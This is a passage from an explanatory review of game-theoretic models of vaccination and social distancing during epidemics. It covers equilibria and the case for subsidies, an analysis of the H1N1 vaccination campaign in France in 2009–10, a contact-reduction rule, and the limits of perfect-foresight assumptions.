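| Average cost per person | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Laguzet and Turinici report similar costs for their own version, though the figures in their text and in a caption don't quite agree.

When individuals stop getting vaccinated on day 10, each remaining susceptible person has a 50% chance of infection. One more vaccination would cost 0.5 and prevent about 0.91 infections, including 0.41 among other people. Even so, the equilibrium achieves about five sixths of the saving a planner could.

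The planner stops vaccinating when the remaining risk is 30%. Individuals would stop at the same moment if a vaccination cost them 0.3, so a subsidy of 0.2 closes the gap. The subsidy is a transfer, so it adds to the total cost only through any harm done by the taxes that fund it. Its right size depends on the epidemic's initial state and how fast clinics can vaccinate, so a health authority would need a forecast to set it.

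Doncel and colleagues also compute equilibria with finitely many players. In their experiments, the cost approaches its mean-field value at the rate 1/N, faster than the 1/√N rate in the general bounds. The boundary at which players switch from vaccinating to not vaccinating moves steadily towards its limit as N grows.

### Choosing a date

In Laguzet and Turinici's model, a person chooses a date for vaccination, or a probability distribution over dates, instead of a rate. This allows many people to get vaccinated at the same instant. If capacity is unlimited in the example above, 26% of the population vaccinate at once in equilibrium. The others are then indifferent between vaccinating and not, because their risk of infection has fallen to 50%. Every susceptible person has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as if they had all been vaccinated. A planner would vaccinate 47% at once and reduce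 the average cost per person from about 0.48 to 0.42. The gap is wider than before because clinic capacity no longer limits how fast the planner can vaccinate people.

Laguzet and Turinici also allow for impatience, which changes the form of the best response. Suppose people discount future costs at rate D per year. Waiting a little longer saves D·r_V per unit of time, because the cost of the vaccine moves further into the future. It also brings a risk βI of infection, which costs r_I − r_V more than the vaccination would have. Someone who plans to get vaccinated therefore waits as long as

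βI·(r_I − r_V) < D·r_V

With r_V = 0.4, r_I = 1 and D = 10, people wait to get vaccinated until about 9% of the population is infected. But D = 10 is an extreme discount rate, since a cost one month away then counts less than half as much as a cost today. With a discount rate of 5% per year, waiting is worthwhile only while fewer than one person in 2,000 is infected, so ordinary impatience makes little difference over a single epidemic.

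### France, 2009–10

Laguzet and Turinici apply their model to the H1N1 influenza epidemic of 2009–10. The French government aimed to vaccinate 70–75% of the population and reached about 8%.

Laguzet and Turinici based the vaccination curve on the official record, adjusted for an estimated effectiveness of 71.9%. They based the infection curve on data from a network of general practitioners and doubled it, assuming that only half of infected people saw a doctor. They took β/γ = 1.35 from the range in the medical literature, then fitted the recovery rate and the initial shares of susceptible and infected people to match the epidemic's peak and total size.

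Laguzet and Turinici had no reliable measurement of r_V/r_I, which depends on how people perceive the two risks, so they inferred it from behaviour. Vaccinations rose sharply until mid-December 2009 and then fell sharply. According to the fitted model, a susceptible person still had a 5–10% chance of infection at that point. If people who stopped seeking vaccination then were following the model's rule, they must have thought the vaccine was 5–10% as bad as the flu. The upper figure is equivalent to believing that one vaccination in ten causes side effects as severe as the disease. Others were still getting vaccinated in March 2010, when the risk of infection was below 1%. Laguzet and Turinici conclude that there were at least two groups with very different views of the vaccine.

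This is an interpretation of the data, not a test of the model, because some value of r_V/r_I would have explained any date on which people stopped getting vaccinated. A test would need a separate measurement of perceived risks, for example from a survey taken before the campaign, and a prediction of when demand would fall. The fall also has other possible explanations, such as its timing just before Christmas. Lack of capacity is unlikely, because many vaccination centres were half empty by then.

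The effect on others was probably large, judging by the fitted numbers. If about 15% of the population caught the disease and the vaccine protected a further 6%, about 63% were still susceptible at the end. The planner's formula then implies that each vaccination prevented roughly seven times as many infections as it spared its recipient. The people who stopped in December therefore stopped too early for the good of the population, even if they were right about the vaccine.

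### Reducing contacts

Before a vaccine exists, people can protect themselves only by meeting fewer others. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2024), in *Nash epidemics*, solve a game of this kind exactly. Time is measured in average infectious periods. Each person chooses a contact rate k, which is R₀ in normal times, where R₀ is the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Deviating from normal life costs (k − R₀)² per period, and an infection costs α in total. Everyone bears the cost of distancing, including those who are already immune, because people may not know whether they have had the disease. In equilibrium,

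k = R₀ − (α·s_f/2)·i

where i is the current infected share and s_f is the share of people who never catch the disease.

The formula comes from setting the marginal cost of distancing equal to its marginal benefit. Infection today is less of a loss to someone who would probably have caught the disease later anyway. If a share s is still susceptible, a susceptible person escapes for good with probability s_f/s, so infection now adds α·s_f/s to their expected loss. Extra contact infects a susceptible person at rate i, and the person is still susceptible with probability s. Multiplying these three terms gives the marginal benefit, α·s_f·i. The marginal cost is 2(R₀ − k).

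People reduce their contacts in proportion to the number of current infections, but they reduce them substantially only if the disease is bad enough. For R₀ = 4, Schnyder and colleagues find that distancing begins to lower the peak noticeably when α, the harm from an infection, is about 59, and the total number of cases when α is about 139. On the same scale, the harm from complete isolation for one infectious period is 16, so an infection has to be as bad as nearly four such periods before the peak changes much.

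People distance in response to current infections, so they relax as soon as the peak has passed. A planner would keep contacts low for longer, because late infections push the total above what herd immunity requires. Schnyder and colleagues still describe the equilibrium as "relatively close" to the optimum. When α is large, the share of people infected exceeds the herd immunity threshold by about 2R₀²/α. With R₀ = 4 and α = 1,000, about 78% of people eventually catch the disease, compared with a minimum of 75% for herd immunity and 98% if nobody reacts. These figures cover only cases, and a planner would also weigh the burden of distancing.

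The proportional rule also appears in *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2026), which uses a more general model where transmission depends on the behaviour of both the susceptible and the infectious person. Whether the equilibrium is unique is less settled for social distancing than for vaccination. *Nash epidemics* covers an epidemic without a final date. *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026) treats a fixed duration in a simpler model without recovery, and describes its results as first steps towards a complete proof.

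### Vaccines and distancing together

The gap between private and social interest is clearest among people who know they are infected. In Liu and Dayanıklı's model, infected people follow the official guideline on contacts exactly, however many others they might infect, because infecting others does them no harm. A little altruism might be enough to change this behaviour. The University of Warwick's *You don't need to be very altruistic to stop an epidemic* quotes Schnyder, who concludes from a later study that people should isolate when ill even if they care only slightly about those they might infect.

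Liu and Dayanıklı also examine people who are troubled by news of infections until they become immune. This concern gives them another reason to become immune, so they vaccinate for longer. For the model without this concern, Liu and Dayanıklı prove that an equilibrium exists. They fix a stopping time for each group, solve the rest of the system and compute new stopping times from the solution. By Brouwer's theorem, some set of stopping times is unchanged by this procedure. The proof covers only short horizons and vaccines that cost less than an infection.

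In *Incorporating Authority Perception, Economic Status, and Behavioral Response in Infectious Disease Control*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a related model to compare policies. They use an online survey, conducted in Illinois from November 2024 to March 2025, to divide the population into six groups by income and by whether people want to follow official advice. The survey also informed parameters such as each group's perceived cost of vaccination.

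| Policy change | Fall in the infection peak, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter contact guideline for infected people | 4.1 to 5.0 |
| Stricter contact guideline for everyone | 6.9 to 9.4 |
| Vaccination as cheap for all groups as for the group with the lowest cost | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The ranges show the differences between groups. Only people who want to follow official advice respond directly to the guidelines. When the guideline becomes stricter for everyone, these followers vaccinate less because they already feel protected, and the rest of the population socialises more.

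Making vaccination cheaper thus has a modest effect on its own. This is consistent with the result of Doncel and colleagues, who prove that people vaccinate too little without a subsidy, because their theorem doesn't give the number of infections a subsidy would prevent. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the cost of vaccination is quadratic, so the best response isn't bang-bang. The survey makes the groups in the model more realistic, but Liu and colleagues only compare simulated policies with one another and don't check them against what people in Illinois did when a policy changed.

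### What people would have to know

These policies assume that people have perfect foresight and optimise exactly. Real people do neither, and their mistakes can have large effects. In the worked example, suppose everyone believes that β/γ is 1.5 when it is really 2. They expect a much milder epidemic and stop vaccinating after one day instead of ten, with 2% of the population vaccinated instead of 16%.

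People may not need to solve the equations to behave well. Schnyder and colleagues argue that anyone can understand the rule "reduce contacts in proportion to current infections", and that a government could announce it. This is a good answer to the objection that people can't solve differential equations, but only a partial answer to the objection about forecasting, because the right proportion depends on s_f, which nobody knows until the epidemic is over. If the disease is serious enough for people to react strongly, s_f is close to 1/R₀ and the government needs only estimates of R₀ and α, though both estimates can be far off early in an epidemic.

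People might also learn. Laguzet and Turinici mention models in which people follow a rule of thumb, imitate one another or gradually discover how risky a vaccine is. One of these, by Bhattacharyya and Bauch, covers the 2009–10 epidemic in North America. Such models are more realistic, but their predictions depend on the learning rule the modeller picks. Learning is more plausible for seasonal flu, where people face a similar decision every year, than for a new disease with a new vaccine.

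Laguzet and Turinici defend the model as a benchmark. They accept that perfect foresight is "never true in reality" and use the model to find where behaviour departs from it. If people in France had been identical and held identical beliefs, they would all have stopped getting vaccinated at the same time. They didn't, which is evidence that they differed, but we can't tell from this whether they differed in their view of the vaccine, their forecast of the epidemic or their willingness to calculate at all.

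The case for a subsidy also relies on this benchmark, because the proof that people stop vaccinating too early assumes that they judge the costs and risks correctly. In the worked example, people who think an infection is twice as bad as it is would keep vaccinating until their remaining risk fell to 25%, below the 30% at which the planner would stop, so they would vaccinate too much even without a subsidy. When people instead exaggerate the risks of the vaccine, as many apparently did in France, the error adds to the effect of self-interest, and accurate information may do as much good as a lower price.
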